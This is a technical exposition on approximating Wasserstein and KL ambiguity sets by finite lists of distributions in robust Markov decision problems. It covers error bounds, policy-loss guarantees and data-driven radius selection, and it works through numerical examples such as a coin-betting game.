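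In higher dimensions, a polytope defined by few half-spaces can still have many corners. A ten-dimensional cube, for example, has 20 faces but 1,024 corners. *Optimal Area-Sensitive Bounds for Polytope Approximation* (2023) distinguishes Dudley's classical theorem, which counts faces, from Bronshteyn and Ivanov's, which counts corners. *A Proof of Dudley's Convex Approximation* (Har-Peled and Jones, 2019) gives a short proof of the version with half-spaces. Bronshteyn and Ivanov's theorem is the relevant one here because the length of a planner's list is the number of corners. It also yields outer lists, because if the convex hull of an inner list comes close to the whole ball, moving each member slightly further from P0 makes the hull contain the ball, provided that no probability becomes negative.

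### How the error shrinks as the list grows

The theorem on corners applies to every bounded, closed convex set with an interior. As Prochno, Schütt and Werner (2021) recount in *Best and random approximation of a convex body by a polytope*, a set in d dimensions contains a polytope with at most N corners that comes within a constant times N^(−2/(d−1)) of every point of the set. They also note that no higher power of 1/N is possible in general. The distributions on m outcomes have d = m − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to 1, so N well-placed members leave an error of order

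N^(−2/(m−2))

If the hull is within Euclidean distance e of every distribution in the ball, the worst expectations of g over the two sets differ by at most e times the Euclidean length of g. The one-step gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as e.

The straight line between two boundary points a distance s apart stays within about s² of the curved boundary. The boundary has m − 2 dimensions, so N points on it are about N^(−1/(m−2)) apart, and squaring this distance gives the rate N^(−2/(m−2)). If the planner instead needed a list member close to every distribution in the ball, the points would have to fill all m − 1 dimensions, and the distance would shrink only like N^(−1/(m−1)).

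| | 3 outcomes | 11 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hull error with N points | N^(−2) | N^(−2/9) |
| List growth needed to halve it | 1.4 times | 23 times |
| Covering error with N points | N^(−1/2) | N^(−1/10) |
| List growth needed to halve it | 4 times | 1,024 times |

*Fine approximation of convex bodies by polytopes* (2017) describes Bronshteyn and Ivanov's construction, which also shows where to put the points. The construction moves each boundary point outwards by a distance of 1, at a right angle to the boundary, and selects points whose moved copies are at least a minimum distance apart. It can select two nearby boundary points if the boundary turns sharply between them, so strongly curved regions get more points. Random placement is simpler, and Prochno and colleagues report that it is almost as good as the best placement. However, they measure the error mainly by the volume that the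 polytope misses, and a small missing volume can still include the worst distribution for some g.

KL balls are no easier to replace by finite sets than the general theorem suggests. *A Geometric Lower Bound Theorem* (2015) quotes a result by Böröczky for convex sets with smooth boundaries, which gives the exact number of corners needed as the permitted error ε goes to 0. The number grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2), as in the general theorem, with a constant that depends on the curvature. A KL ball that stays away from zero probabilities has such a boundary. Small KL balls are close to the hardest case, because they are nearly stretched Euclidean balls. By a theorem of Macbeath, which Prochno and colleagues also recount, no convex set of a given volume is harder to fill with an N-corner polytope than a Euclidean ball.

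Suppose there are 11 outcomes, as in the ten-coin game, and an inner list must provide at least 90 per cent of a small KL ball's protection for every g. Then, for every g, some list member must lie within 26 degrees of the worst direction. The directions within 26 degrees of any one member make up only 0.008 per cent of the sphere in ten dimensions, so the list must have at least 12,500 members. By the same argument, a list that provides half of the protection must have at least 18 members.

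### Covering numbers in KL divergence

Information theorists have studied a stricter version of the problem, the covering number in KL divergence for all distributions on d outcomes. *Capacity of Noisy Permutation Channels* (Tang and Polyanskiy, 2021) defines it as the smallest number of listed distributions such that every distribution P has a listed Q with D(P‖Q) ≤ ε. The listed distribution is the second argument, as P0 is in the planner's ball.

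Ordinary volume arguments are awkward here because KL balls of the same radius differ in volume, as *Divergence Covering* (Tang, 2022) explains. The balls are largest near the middle of the simplex, the set of all distributions on the d outcomes. With three outcomes and a very small radius, the ball around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) has about 19 times the area of the ball around (0.01, 0.01, 0.98).

Tang's lower bound on the covering number is

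(1/(8ε))^((d−1)/2)

At ε = 0.01, this is at least 13 distributions for three outcomes and about 305,000 for eleven. Her upper bounds have the same exponent but contain an extra factor, either log d inside the power or log(1/ε) in front of it. In *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026) remove these factors by proving an upper bound of (C/ε)^((d−1)/2) for every ε up to 1, where C does not depend on d.

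To handle the steep slope near zero, their proof first covers the simplex in Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities and stays finite when some of them are zero. Within each piece of the cover, it then selects at most 2^(8d) distributions such that every member of the piece has probabilities at most 32 times those of a selected one. With these ratios bounded, a small Hellinger distance implies a small KL divergence. The result settles how the covering number grows, but the proof does not give a list small enough to use, because its constant C is about 2 × 10^13. For three outcomes and ε = 0.01, the upper bound is 2 × 10^15 distributions and the lower bound is 13.

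The exponent depends on the dimension of the set rather than on the number of outcomes. Suppose the next state depends on which of three hidden causes is present, and the planner knows the next-state distribution for each cause but not how likely the causes are. All plausible distributions are mixtures of three known ones. A result of Tang and Polyanskiy implies that covering these mixtures takes no more distributions than covering the simplex on three outcomes, even if there are eleven possible next states.

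A planner only needs expectations to be close, which is a weaker condition than closeness in KL. If D(P‖Q) ≤ ε, then by Pinsker's inequality the expectations of a function g under P and Q differ by at most √(ε/2) times the range of g. But expectations can be close even when P and Q are far apart in KL. For example, if Q = (0, 0.5, 0.5), P = (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) and g = (0, 3, 4), the expectations differ by only 0.0035, but D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives the first outcome zero probability.

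As with the Wasserstein ball, covering does not account for the benefit of mixtures. In the three-outcome example, the eight reweightings give the worst-case mean of any function with a standard deviation of 1.5 to within 0.043. Yet P0 has a KL divergence of at least 0.046 from each of them, and adding more boundary points would hardly lower that minimum. KL covering numbers therefore overstate how many distributions are needed for an accurate worst-case value.

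### When the next state is continuous

If P0 has a density, as it does when the next state is a temperature or a price, every point has probability zero under P0. Any distribution on finitely many points then has infinite KL divergence from P0, so the ones that approximate a Wasserstein ball lie outside every KL ball around P0, however large the radius.

The candidates must instead be reweightings of P0, each defined by a non-negative weight function w with mean 1 under P0. The expectation of g under a candidate is E_{P0}[w·g], and the candidate's KL divergence from P0 is E_{P0}[w ln w]. The exponential reweightings have this form and work as before, but with infinitely many possible outcomes, the directions to cover no longer form a finite-dimensional sphere.

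Dividing the state space into K cells and keeping w constant within each cell makes the problem finite. The divergence then depends only on the cell probabilities, so every construction for K outcomes applies, with g replaced by its nominal average in each cell. Any P in the ball can be approximated this way by averaging its weights within each cell. This leaves the cell probabilities unchanged and can't raise the divergence, because w ln w is convex. It changes the expectation of g by at most the largest variation of g within a cell.

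That bound is often loose. For example, if P0 is uniform between 0 and 1, g(y) = y and ρ = 0.05, the exact worst-case mean is 0.4092. Using ten equal cells gives 0.4096, an error of 0.0004, while the bound allows 0.1.

Refining the cells cannot give positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P0. For example, if a shop can sell out, its stock is exactly zero with positive probability, but a nominal model with a density gives that event probability zero. The planner must then either add a point mass at zero to P0 before building the list or use a Wasserstein ball.

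## How the error grows in the worst-case value

A list inside the ball can leave out the worst models, so the worst-case value computed from it is either right or too high. A list whose convex hull contains the ball may include models worse than any in the ball, so its value is either right or too low. In both cases the error is at most the one-step gap δ divided by 1 − γ, and some problems reach this bound.

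### The direction of the error

Let V_ball and V_list be the optimal worst-case values over the ball and over the list, and let T_ball and T_list be the two robust Bellman operators. If every listed distribution belongs to the ball, then T_list V ≥ T_ball V for every V, because the minimum over a subset is never below the minimum over the whole set.

This settles the direction for one step. Over the whole horizon, the argument also needs the operators to be monotone, which means that raising V in some states never lowers TV in any state. Hence

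V_ball = T_ball V_ball ≤ T_list V_ball ≤ T_list (T_list V_ball) ≤ …

The first inequality compares the two operators on the same function. Each later inequality follows from applying T_list to both sides of the previous one. Applying T_list repeatedly converges to V_list, so V_ball ≤ V_list in every state. Grand-Clément uses a similar chain to show that no policy based only on the current state has a worst-case value above the fixed point of the robust operator. For an outer list, the inequalities are reversed.

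An outer list's value is therefore a valid guarantee for the ball, but an inner list's value may be higher than the ball's worst-case value. If an inner list includes P0, its value is still no higher than the nominal one. The value of a list that is partly outside the ball and doesn't enclose it can be too high or too low, and the direction of the error may differ between states.

### Bounding the gap in one step

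Fix a state–action pair and an inner list, and let P be the worst distribution in the ball for g, the reward plus the discounted value. The list's worst expectation is at most the expectation under any listed distribution Q, so the gap is at most E_Q[g] − E_P[g]. For any transport plan Γ that turns P into Q,

E_Q[g] − E_P[g] = sum of Γ(x,y) · ( g(y) − g(x) ) ≤ L · sum of Γ(x,y) · d(x,y)

where L is the largest change in g per unit of distance. With the cheapest plan, the right-hand side is L · W_1(P,Q).

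A second bound on the gap does not depend on how far probability mass moves. The total variation between P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities, which equals the mass that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving a unit of mass changes the expectation of g by at most the range of g, so the gap is at most the range of g times the total variation.

In both bounds, Q may be a mixture of listed distributions. In the three-outcome example with P0 = (0.25, 0.50, 0.25), g = (0, 3, 4), a W_1 radius of 0.2 and the grid with n = 10, the worst distribution in the ball is (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). The nearest listed distributions are at a W_1 distance of 0.1 from it, which gives a bound of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. An equal mixture of two listed distributions, (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is 0.05 away, which lowers the bound to 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The total variation distance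 between this mixture and the worst distribution is also 0.05, and the range of g is 4, so the second bound is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The true gap is 0.1.

The slope bound is tighter when g changes gradually and the mass moves only a short distance, while the range bound is tighter when g jumps once and is otherwise flat, as the payoff of a bet does. In the ten-coin game, a payoff can jump by 2 between neighbouring outcomes, so the slope bound is 20 for a unit of mass that crosses all ten steps, even though no payoff can change by more than 2.

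### From one step to the whole horizon

The values V_ball and V_list are the fixed points of their operators, and both operators are γ-contractions. With ‖·‖ again the largest absolute difference over states,

‖V_list − V_ball‖ = ‖T_list V_list − T_ball V_ball‖

≤ ‖T_list V_list − T_list V_ball‖ + ‖T_list V_ball − T_ball V_ball‖

≤ γ ‖V_list − V_ball‖ + δ

The first line replaces each value function by its own update. The second adds and subtracts T_list V_ball. In the third, the contraction property bounds the first term. The second term compares the list and the ball on the same function, so for each action their worst expectations differ by at most δ, and taking the best action can't widen that difference. Moving the term with γ to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives

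‖V_list − V_ball‖ ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

Sester and Decker prove this for the values of state–action pairs, using the same steps. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of either set, so it also applies to KL balls and to outer lists. It assumes that the planner computes the expectations exactly; sampling adds further error.

With a finite horizon of H steps, the factor 1/(1 − γ) becomes 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1). At γ = 0.95, the first 14 steps contribute about half of the infinite-horizon total of 20. Without discounting, the bound is H·δ.

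The gap δ in the proof only has to hold for one function, V_ball, but the planner doesn't know this function. Exchanging the roles of the two operators gives a version that the planner can compute:

‖V_list − V_ball‖ ≤ ‖V_list − T_ball V_list‖ / (1 − γ)

This check takes one exact update over the ball, starting from the final values computed with the list. Grand-Clément gives the same inequality, for a single operator, as a stopping rule for value iteration. A planner whose exact solver is slow could therefore use the list for every round and run the solver only once, at the end, to check the result.

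### An example that reaches the limit

Suppose the three positions are the states, the rewards for landing in them are g = (0, 3, 4), and there is only one action. Suppose also that every state has the same nominal next-state distribution and the same W_1 ball. The value is then the same in every state and satisfies V = (worst mean of g) + γV, so at γ = 0.95 it is 20 times the worst mean.

| Set of models | Worst mean of g | Value at γ = 0.95 |
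|---|---|---|
| P0 alone | 2.500 | 50.0 |
| Grid with n = 8 | 2.125 | 42.5 |
| Grid with n = 10 | 2.000 | 40.0 |
| Grid with n = 30 | 1.933 | 38.7 |
| Whole W_1 ball | 1.900 | 38.0 |

For n = 10, the one-step gap of 0.1 becomes an error of 2, exactly δ/(1 − γ), so no factor smaller than 1/(1 − γ) can hold for all problems. At γ = 0.99 the values are 190 and 200, and the error is 10. The check with one exact update also gives the exact error here. Applying the ball's operator to the list's value of 40 gives 1.9 + 0.95 × 40 = 39.9, which is 0.1 lower, and dividing 0.1 by 0.05 gives 2.

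As a share of the value, the error does not grow with the horizon, because the value grows too. The list overstates the value by about 5 per cent whatever γ is. It also keeps five-sixths of the ball's protection, the same share as over one step. Compared with the nominal model, the ball lowers the value by 12 and the list lowers it by 10, while the ball lowers the one-step mean by 0.6 and the list lowers it by 0.5.

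The exact worst-case value over the KL ball of radius 0.05 is about 40.1 in this problem. The inner list of eight reweightings gives 40.6 and the outer list built from eight half-spaces gives 39.6, so a planner who uses both knows the value to within 1.

The error reaches its limit because the gap recurs at every step. But in the example with Start, Good and Bad, only the move out of Start is uncertain, and the agent makes it every second step, so the factor is 1/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9 this is 5.3, compared with 10 in the general bound. If the agent passes through an uncertain state only once, the error doesn't accumulate. For inner lists, applying the proof state by state gives a tighter bound. The error in a state is at most the expected discounted sum of the gaps at the pairs the agent visits from there, if it follows the list's optimal policy and the next states come from suitable listed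 models.

### The complete bound for the Wasserstein grid

For a grid of probabilities that are multiples of 1/n, the one-step gap is at most (L_r + γL_V)(q + 1)d_n, where d_n = D · m^(1/q) / n^(1/q). Dividing by 1 − γ gives Sester and Decker's bound on the error in the worst-case value, C / n^(1/q), with

C = (L_r + γL_V) · (q + 1) · D · m^(1/q) / (1 − γ)

The only new factor is 1/(1 − γ). The factor L_r + γL_V bounds the slope of g, and D · m^(1/q) comes from the rounding. The factor q + 1 is the sum of 1 for the rounding and q for the pull towards P0.

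Moving every distribution in the ball a fraction λ of the way to P0 reduces the one-step protection by exactly that fraction. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, use such mixtures to make robust decisions less conservative in one-period problems. They prove that the optimal value changes at most in proportion to the mixing weight.

The radius ε doesn't appear in C. It only determines how fine the grid must be for the bound to apply, which is when n exceeds m(D/ε)^q. Every member of the ball is within ε of P0, so any inner list that includes P0 has a one-step gap of at most (L_r + γL_V)ε. The grid bound improves on this only when n exceeds m((q + 1)D/ε)^q. Halving the radius doubles this threshold for q = 1 and quadruples it for q = 2, so for small balls the grid bound is no improvement until the grid is very fine.

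For KL balls, the grid bound derived earlier can take the place of δ. It contains the range of g, which is at most R/(1 − γ) if the rewards have range R. Under the same conditions on n, the error in the worst-case value is then at most

R / (1 − γ)² · (m/n) · ( ln n / √(2ρ) + 1/4 )

The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the values of two states can differ by much more than a single reward. In the Wasserstein bound, L_V can contain the same factor.

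### The slope of the value function

How steep V becomes depends on how long a difference between two starting states persists. Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, measure this with a constant L_P, the largest W_q distance between the next-state distributions of two states (or two actions) per unit of distance between them. They start from a guess whose slope is at most L_r, where L_r now also covers changes in the current state and the action. After n Bellman updates under a fixed model, the slope is at most

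L_r · [ 1 + L_P (1 + γ) · ( 1 + γL_P + … + (γL_P)^(n−1) ) ]

If γL_P is below 1, the expression approaches L_r(1 + L_P)/(1 − γL_P). At γ = 0.95, it gives these multiples of L_r:

| L_P | After 10 updates | After 50 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 16.6 | 37.0 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 46.2 | about 11,700 | none |

The lemma for a single model also holds for W_1 balls. Suppose two balls have the same radius and their centres are a distance w apart. Mixing a member of the first ball with the centre of the second, in the right proportion, gives a member of the second ball that is at most w from the original member. The worst cases from two neighbouring states therefore differ by no more than the lemma's bound. With finitely many states, the slope also stays bounded, because the values all lie within R/(1 − γ) of each other.

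A steep value function can make the error much larger. Suppose an agent on a long line stays where it is under the nominal model and receives a reward equal to its position after each step. The adversary can lower its average position by ε per step, but the worst listed model lowers it by only ε − w. The expected position under the list is therefore too high by w after one step, 2w after two steps and so on. The discounted total is w/(1 − γ)², or 400w at γ = 0.95. Here V has a slope of 20, so the one-step gap is 20w, and the discounted sum over all steps multiplies that by another 20.

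The main theorem of Neufeld and Sester applies the same reasoning to the gap between the nominal and the robust value. If the nominal model is the centre of the ball and γL_P is below 1, their bound equals

L_r · ε · (1 + γ) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_P) )

The error bound doubles if the comparison is with a model in the ball other than its center. Neufeld and Sester's earlier Q-learning paper gives a version of the bound for finite state and action spaces that needs no regularity assumptions on the transition model or reward.

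If an inner list includes P0, its value lies between the robust and nominal values, so this bound also limits the list's error. In the repeated three-outcome problem, the bound is 23.4, while the true gap between the nominal and robust values is 12. The bound is larger only because of the factor 1 + γ, which allows for rewards that depend on the current state, and the rewards in this problem don't.

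### How loose the bound is in the coin game

In Sester and Decker's coin game, m = 11, D = 10 and γ = 0.95, and the jump of 2 between neighbouring outcomes makes L_r equal to 2. Take the W_1 ball of radius 1 around the fair-coin distribution. The most favourable assumption for the bound is that V is flat, with L_V = 0. Then

C = 2 × 2 × 10 × 11 / 0.05 = 8,800

and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes n = 88,000. The full grid at that n has about 8 × 10^42 distributions. The next throw doesn't depend on the current state, so the true L_V is at most 2, and using 2 would raise n to 171,600.

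Even a much weaker guarantee would require an impractically large grid. Betting optimally on fair coins is worth at most 7.73 from any state, and never betting guarantees 0 under every model, so any list that includes the fair-coin distribution has an error of at most 7.73. The bound falls below 7.73 only when n reaches about 1,140, and the grid then has about 10^24 distributions.

Better constants reduce the required n only modestly, which does not make the grid usable because the number of grid distributions grows roughly like n^10. The sharper estimate of the mass moved by rounding divides n by four, to 22,000, and leaves about 7 × 10^36 distributions. Using the range of the payoffs instead of their slope for the rounding step lowers n to 12,100 and leaves about 2 × 10^34 distributions.

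These figures rule out the full grid as a practical way to obtain a guarantee from this proof. The actual error of a coarser grid may be far smaller than the proof's bound, as it was in the three-outcome example.

They also don't show that an accurate list for the coin game must be long. Suppose the planner lists, for each state–action pair, only the distribution in the ball that is worst for V_ball. Then T_list V_ball = T_ball V_ball = V_ball, so V_ball is also the fixed point of T_list and the error is zero. There are 33 pairs, so this list has at most 33 distributions. But the planner can't write it down in advance, because finding the distributions requires V_ball, the value function that the list was supposed to approximate. The grid is so large because it has to work for every value function with the given slope.

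## What the computed policy is guaranteed

Planning against a list produces a policy π and a value V_list, the policy's worst-case value over the list. Over the ball, the same policy may have a lower worst-case value. Call this V^π_ball, and let V_ball again be the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve over the ball. For an inner list,

V^π_ball ≤ V_ball ≤ V_list

V_list can therefore be too high because the list may leave out the worst models and because π may not be the best policy for the ball.

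### How much the policy can lose

Sester and Decker state their approximation results for values. The following bounds for policies are a derivation that uses the same contraction argument.

Let T^π_list and T^π_ball be the two robust operators with the actions fixed by π, so that only the minimum over models remains. Since π is optimal for the list, V_list is the fixed point of T^π_list, while V^π_ball is the fixed point of T^π_ball. Comparing the two fixed points as before gives

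V_list − V^π_ball ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

For an inner list, V_ball is no higher than V_list, so the policy also loses at most δ/(1 − γ) against the best policy for the ball. Here δ is the gap for V_list, a function the planner has already computed.

An outer list has the same loss bound. Its value V_list is at most V^π_ball, so the loss is at most V_ball − V_list ≤ δ/(1 − γ). If a list lies partly outside the ball without enclosing it, both errors can occur together, and the bound becomes 2δ/(1 − γ).

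The factor of 2 in the bound 2δ/(1 − γ) is necessary. Suppose γ = 0.95 and two actions have worst mean rewards over the ball of 1.9 and just under 2.1 per step. If the list overstates the first by δ = 0.1 and understates the second by the same amount, the first looks slightly better. The planner then chooses the first and loses almost 0.2 per step, or almost 4 in total discounted reward, while the bound is exactly 4.

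For single models, a bound of this kind already exists. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, study the loss from running a policy on the true model when it is optimal for an approximate one. They minimise costs that depend on the current state and action. Let J_true and J_approx be the optimal discounted costs under the two models, and let d(J) be the largest difference, over state–action pairs, between the expectations of J(s') under the two models. If the costs are known, the loss is at most each of the following:

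2γ/(1 − γ)² · d(J_true)

γ/(1 − γ) · [ d(J_true) + d(J_approx) ]

2γ/(1 − γ) · d(J_approx)

The third bound corresponds to the general bound for lists, with one model in place of each set. The first needs only the true model's value function, but at γ = 0.95 it multiplies d by 760, compared with 38 for the third. In the second and third bounds, an error of up to c in the costs adds 2c/(1 − γ), a source of loss that an ambiguity set of transition models doesn't cover.

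Zhou and colleagues assume that the action set is compact, costs are bounded and continuous, and transition probabilities vary continuously with the state and action. The policy may jump between actions at neighbouring states, as optimal policies often do. The earlier slope bound also applies to d(J), using the largest W_1 distance between the two models' next-state distributions.

### A check after planning

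The planner can replace the general bound with a number for the policy at hand. For each state s, the planner solves the exact one-step ball problem for the chosen action π(s), using V_list for the next state's value, and records the largest shortfall:

κ = max over s of { V_list(s) − min over P in the ball of E_P[ r(s,π(s),s') + γV_list(s') ] }

Then, in every state,

V^π_ball ≥ V_list − κ / (1 − γ)

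The proof applies T^π_ball to V_list − c, where c = κ/(1 − γ). Applying T^π_ball to V_list lowers it by at most κ in any state, and subtracting c from the next-state values lowers the result by another γc. Since κ + γc = c, the updated function is at least V_list − c in every state. Further updates also stay at or above V_list − c and converge to V^π_ball, so V^π_ball ≥ V_list − c in every state.

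The check solves one ball problem per state, or 11 for the ten-coin game. The earlier check on the error in the value covers every action, so it solves 33. The argument doesn't require V_list to be exact or the list to lie inside the ball, so it also works for a learner's approximate value function. The guarantee still holds if the solver stops the dual search early.

We now add a safe action, which pays 1.95 per step regardless of the next state, to the repeated three-outcome problem with γ = 0.95 and a W_1 ball of radius 0.2. The original action, now the risky one, pays g = (0, 3, 4) depending on the next state.

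| Action | Worst mean, grid with n = 10 | Value over the list | Worst mean, ball | Value over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 2.00 | 40 | 1.90 | 38 |
| Safe | 1.95 | 39 | 1.95 | 39 |

A planner who uses the grid chooses the risky action and reports a value of 40. Over the ball, this policy guarantees only 38, while the safe action would guarantee 39. For the risky action, the exact one-step problem gives 1.9 + 0.95 × 40 = 39.9, which is 0.1 below the reported value. Dividing this shortfall by 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 gives 2, so the check returns 40 − 2 = 38. Because the grid is an inner list, the best policy for the ball can be at most 2 better than the chosen one; it is actually 1 better.

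The check also applies to a planner who ignores the uncertainty, because P0 alone is a list with one member. That planner also chooses the risky action and reports a value of 50. The shortfall is 0.6 and the guarantee is again 38. So a policy can have a worst-case guarantee without coming from robust planning, though robust planning searches for the policy with the best guarantee.

The check is exact in this example because the shortfall is the same at every step, but it can be pessimistic elsewhere. In the example with Start, Good and Bad, suppose the policy always takes a1 and the list contains probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 of reaching Good. The KL ball of radius 0.05 includes probabilities as low as 0.55. At γ = 0.9, the list value at Start is 2.84 and the shortfall there is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the check guarantees a value of 2.39. The policy's true worst-case value over the ball is 2.61,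 because only every second move is uncertain. A planner can compute this exact value by applying T^π_ball repeatedly until the values converge, and can also add the worst distributions found along the way to the list before replanning.

For long-run average reward, the guarantee is the list's average minus the shortfall, which is not divided by 1 − γ. In the three-outcome problem, this gives 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 per step. Zhou and colleagues use the single-model version of this argument as a lemma for average costs.

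### When the choice of action cannot change

Let Q_list(s,a) and Q_ball(s,a) be the worst-case values, over the list and the ball respectively, of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If the list is inside the ball, Q_list is at least Q_ball and at most δ/(1 − γ) higher. So if the best action under Q_list leads every other action by more than δ/(1 − γ), it is also the best action for the ball, because subtracting the largest possible error from its value still leaves it ahead. If the list is not inside the ball, a lead of more than 2δ/(1 − γ) is enough.

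This condition is sufficient but hard to meet. In the three-outcome problem, Q_list is 40 for the risky action and 1.95 + 0.95 × 40 = 39.95 for the safe one. The risky action leads by only 0.05, and the lead of more than 2 that the condition requires would be possible only if the safe action had a negative reward.

Much of the error in Q_list comes from the next state's value, and it affects every action. If e(s) = V_list(s) − V_ball(s), then for an inner list it is enough that the lead exceeds

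δ + γ ( largest e − smallest e )

In the three-outcome problem, e is the same in every state, so a lead of 0.1 is enough. The choice is then certain to be right if the safe action's reward is less than 1.9, which is exactly the threshold below which the risky action is better over the ball.

A list can also be inaccurate for some actions and still give the correct value. With n = 30, the grid still overstates the worst mean of the risky action, at 1.933 instead of 1.9. This is below 1.95, so the planner chooses the safe action and reports the correct value, 39.

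An outer list can cause the opposite mistake. For the KL ball of radius 0.05, the risky action has a worst mean of 2.007 and guarantees a value of about 40.1. Its worst mean falls to 1.868 over the corners of the enclosing L1 ball, so the planner takes the safe action. The reported 39 is a valid guarantee, but the risky action would have guaranteed 1.1 more.

### If the true model is not on the list

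So far the comparison has been with the worst model in the ball. The policy will run under the true law, which may change from step to step, and its guaranteed return depends on where that law lies.

If the true next-state distribution is always in the convex hull of the list for the current state and action, the policy earns at least V_list, with no correction.

If the true transition model can lie outside the hull but stays in the ball, the planner has to subtract the gap term from V_list. The policy's expected return is then at least V_list − κ/(1 − γ), the bound computed in the check.

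For a true distribution outside the ball, let η be its W_1 distance from the nearest member of the ball, or the largest such distance if there are several pairs. Let L be the largest change in r + γV_list per unit of distance. The expectation under the true distribution can then be at most Lη below the worst one over the ball, and the argument for the check gives a guarantee of

V_list − (κ + Lη) / (1 − γ)

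In the three-outcome problem, the planner with the n = 10 grid always takes the risky action. L is 3, and all three guarantees hold:

| True distribution | Position | Guaranteed value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | In the hull | 40 | 41 |
| (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | In the ball, outside the hull | 38 | 38 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 0.1 outside the ball | 32 | 32 |

Being outside the ball by 0.1 weakens the guarantee by 6 here, three times the list's own error. The planner can compute L and κ but can't observe η, so the last formula is mainly useful for judging how quickly the guarantee deteriorates.

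For a KL ball, the same argument works with total variation in place of W_1 and the range of r + γV_list in place of L. The argument also covers true distributions with infinite divergence from P0. Suppose an outcome with probability zero under P0 has a true probability of 0.01, and the true distribution conditional on the other outcomes is in the ball. No KL ball around P0 contains the true distribution, but its total variation distance from the ball is at most 0.01. With a range of 4 and γ = 0.95, the extra correction is at most 0.8.

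### Compared with knowing the true model

A guarantee on earnings doesn't tell the planner how much an agent who knew the true model would have earned. Neufeld and Sester bound the difference between the optimal value under the true model, V_true, and the robust value:

0 ≤ V_true − V_ball ≤ 2L_r ε (1 + γ) / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γL_P) )

The factor of 2 comes from the triangle inequality. The true and worst-case distributions are each within ε of the ball's centre, so they are within 2ε of each other. The factor disappears if the true model is the centre.

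The theorem requires the true distribution to be in the ball for every state–action pair, the centre of the ball to vary continuously with the state and action, and γL_P to be below 1. L_r and L_P are the slope constants introduced earlier for the reward and the transition model, with L_P here belonging to the true model. If the reward is unbounded, q must also be at least 2, and there are further conditions on the centre and the discount factor.

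The bound grows linearly with ε and is the same for every starting state. It contains neither the number of states nor the dimension of the state or action space. A policy that is optimal for the ball earns at least V_ball under the true model, so it falls short of V_true by at most this bound. For a policy from an inner list, adding κ/(1 − γ) gives a valid bound.

Neufeld and Sester illustrate the theorem with a version of the coin game in which the player loses nothing on a tie, so L_r is 1. The next throw doesn't depend on the last, so L_P is 0. At γ = 0.45, when both the centre and the true model are fair coins, the bound is 2.64ε. But no policy can earn more than 1/0.55 = 1.82, and never betting earns 0, so the bound is informative only for radii ε below about 0.69.

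In the three-outcome problem, if P0 is the true distribution, the optimal policy for the ball takes the safe action and earns 39, which is 11 less than the 50 earned by the risky action. The earlier bound on this loss was 23.4. The planner that uses the n = 10 grid is less cautious than the one that uses the ball, so it takes the risky action and loses nothing, since caution is unnecessary under P0.

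### Setting the radius from data

In all these results, the planner chooses the radius, ε or ρ. If P0 consists of observed frequencies, the planner can choose the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a given probability, called the coverage probability. The following radii come from standard statistical inequalities and approximations for k independent observations of one state–action pair, with a permitted failure probability p.

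For states on a line, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error in the observed cumulative frequencies. With probability at least 1 − p, none of them is off by more than √(ln(2/p)/(2k)). The W_1 distance adds up these errors over a total length D, so a sufficient radius is

ε = D · √( ln(2/p) / (2k) )

With D = 2 and p = 0.05, a radius of 0.2 requires 185 observations. In the ten-coin game, where D = 10, 185 observations give a radius of 1.

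For m states that are not on a line, the planner can use the inequality that Sester and Decker apply to simulator samples. It limits the sum of the absolute errors in the observed frequencies to √((2/k) ln((2^m − 2)/p)), and multiplying this limit by D/2 gives a W_1 radius. For the three outcomes, a radius of 0.2 then requires 240 observations. Because this radius depends on the number of states, the bound of Neufeld and Sester is independent of dimension only when ε is fixed. In continuous spaces of dimension d > 2, the typical W_1 error of observed frequencies can shrink only like k^(−1/d), so halving it in ten dimensions can require about 1,000 times as much data.

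For a KL ball, 2k times the divergence approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom when k is large. With three outcomes this gives the simple formula

ρ = ln(1/p) / k

so a radius of 0.05 corresponds to about 60 observations at 95 per cent coverage. With 11 outcomes it takes about 183. The approximation requires every possible outcome to appear many times in the data. In the earlier example, where 50 observations miss a rare outcome about 60 per cent of the time, coverage can't exceed 40 per cent at any radius.

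At the same sample size, the formula used to set the radius can affect the worst mean more than the choice of ball does. With 60 observations, the inequality for the line gives a W_1 radius of 0.35 and a worst mean of 1.45, while the KL ball gives a worst mean of 2.01. The W_1 inequality holds for every distribution, whereas the KL radius comes from a large-sample approximation. A normal approximation for W_1, using P0 to estimate the variances, gives a radius of about 0.18 and a worst mean of 1.95, much closer to the KL result.

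### What coverage means, and how a list can void it

A coverage probability of 95 per cent means that if many planners each collected fresh data and built a ball in this way, at least 95 per cent of the balls would contain the true distribution. The probability applies to the procedure, because any particular ball either contains the true distribution or doesn't.

A guarantee for the whole policy requires the balls for all state–action pairs to contain their true distributions at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide p by the number of pairs. For the 33 pairs of the coin game, this raises the W_1 radius by only about 40 per cent. A planner who keeps collecting data and stops when the result looks good also needs a radius valid at every sample size simultaneously. Sester and Decker ensure this in their bound for simulators by including a factor proportional to k² inside the logarithm.

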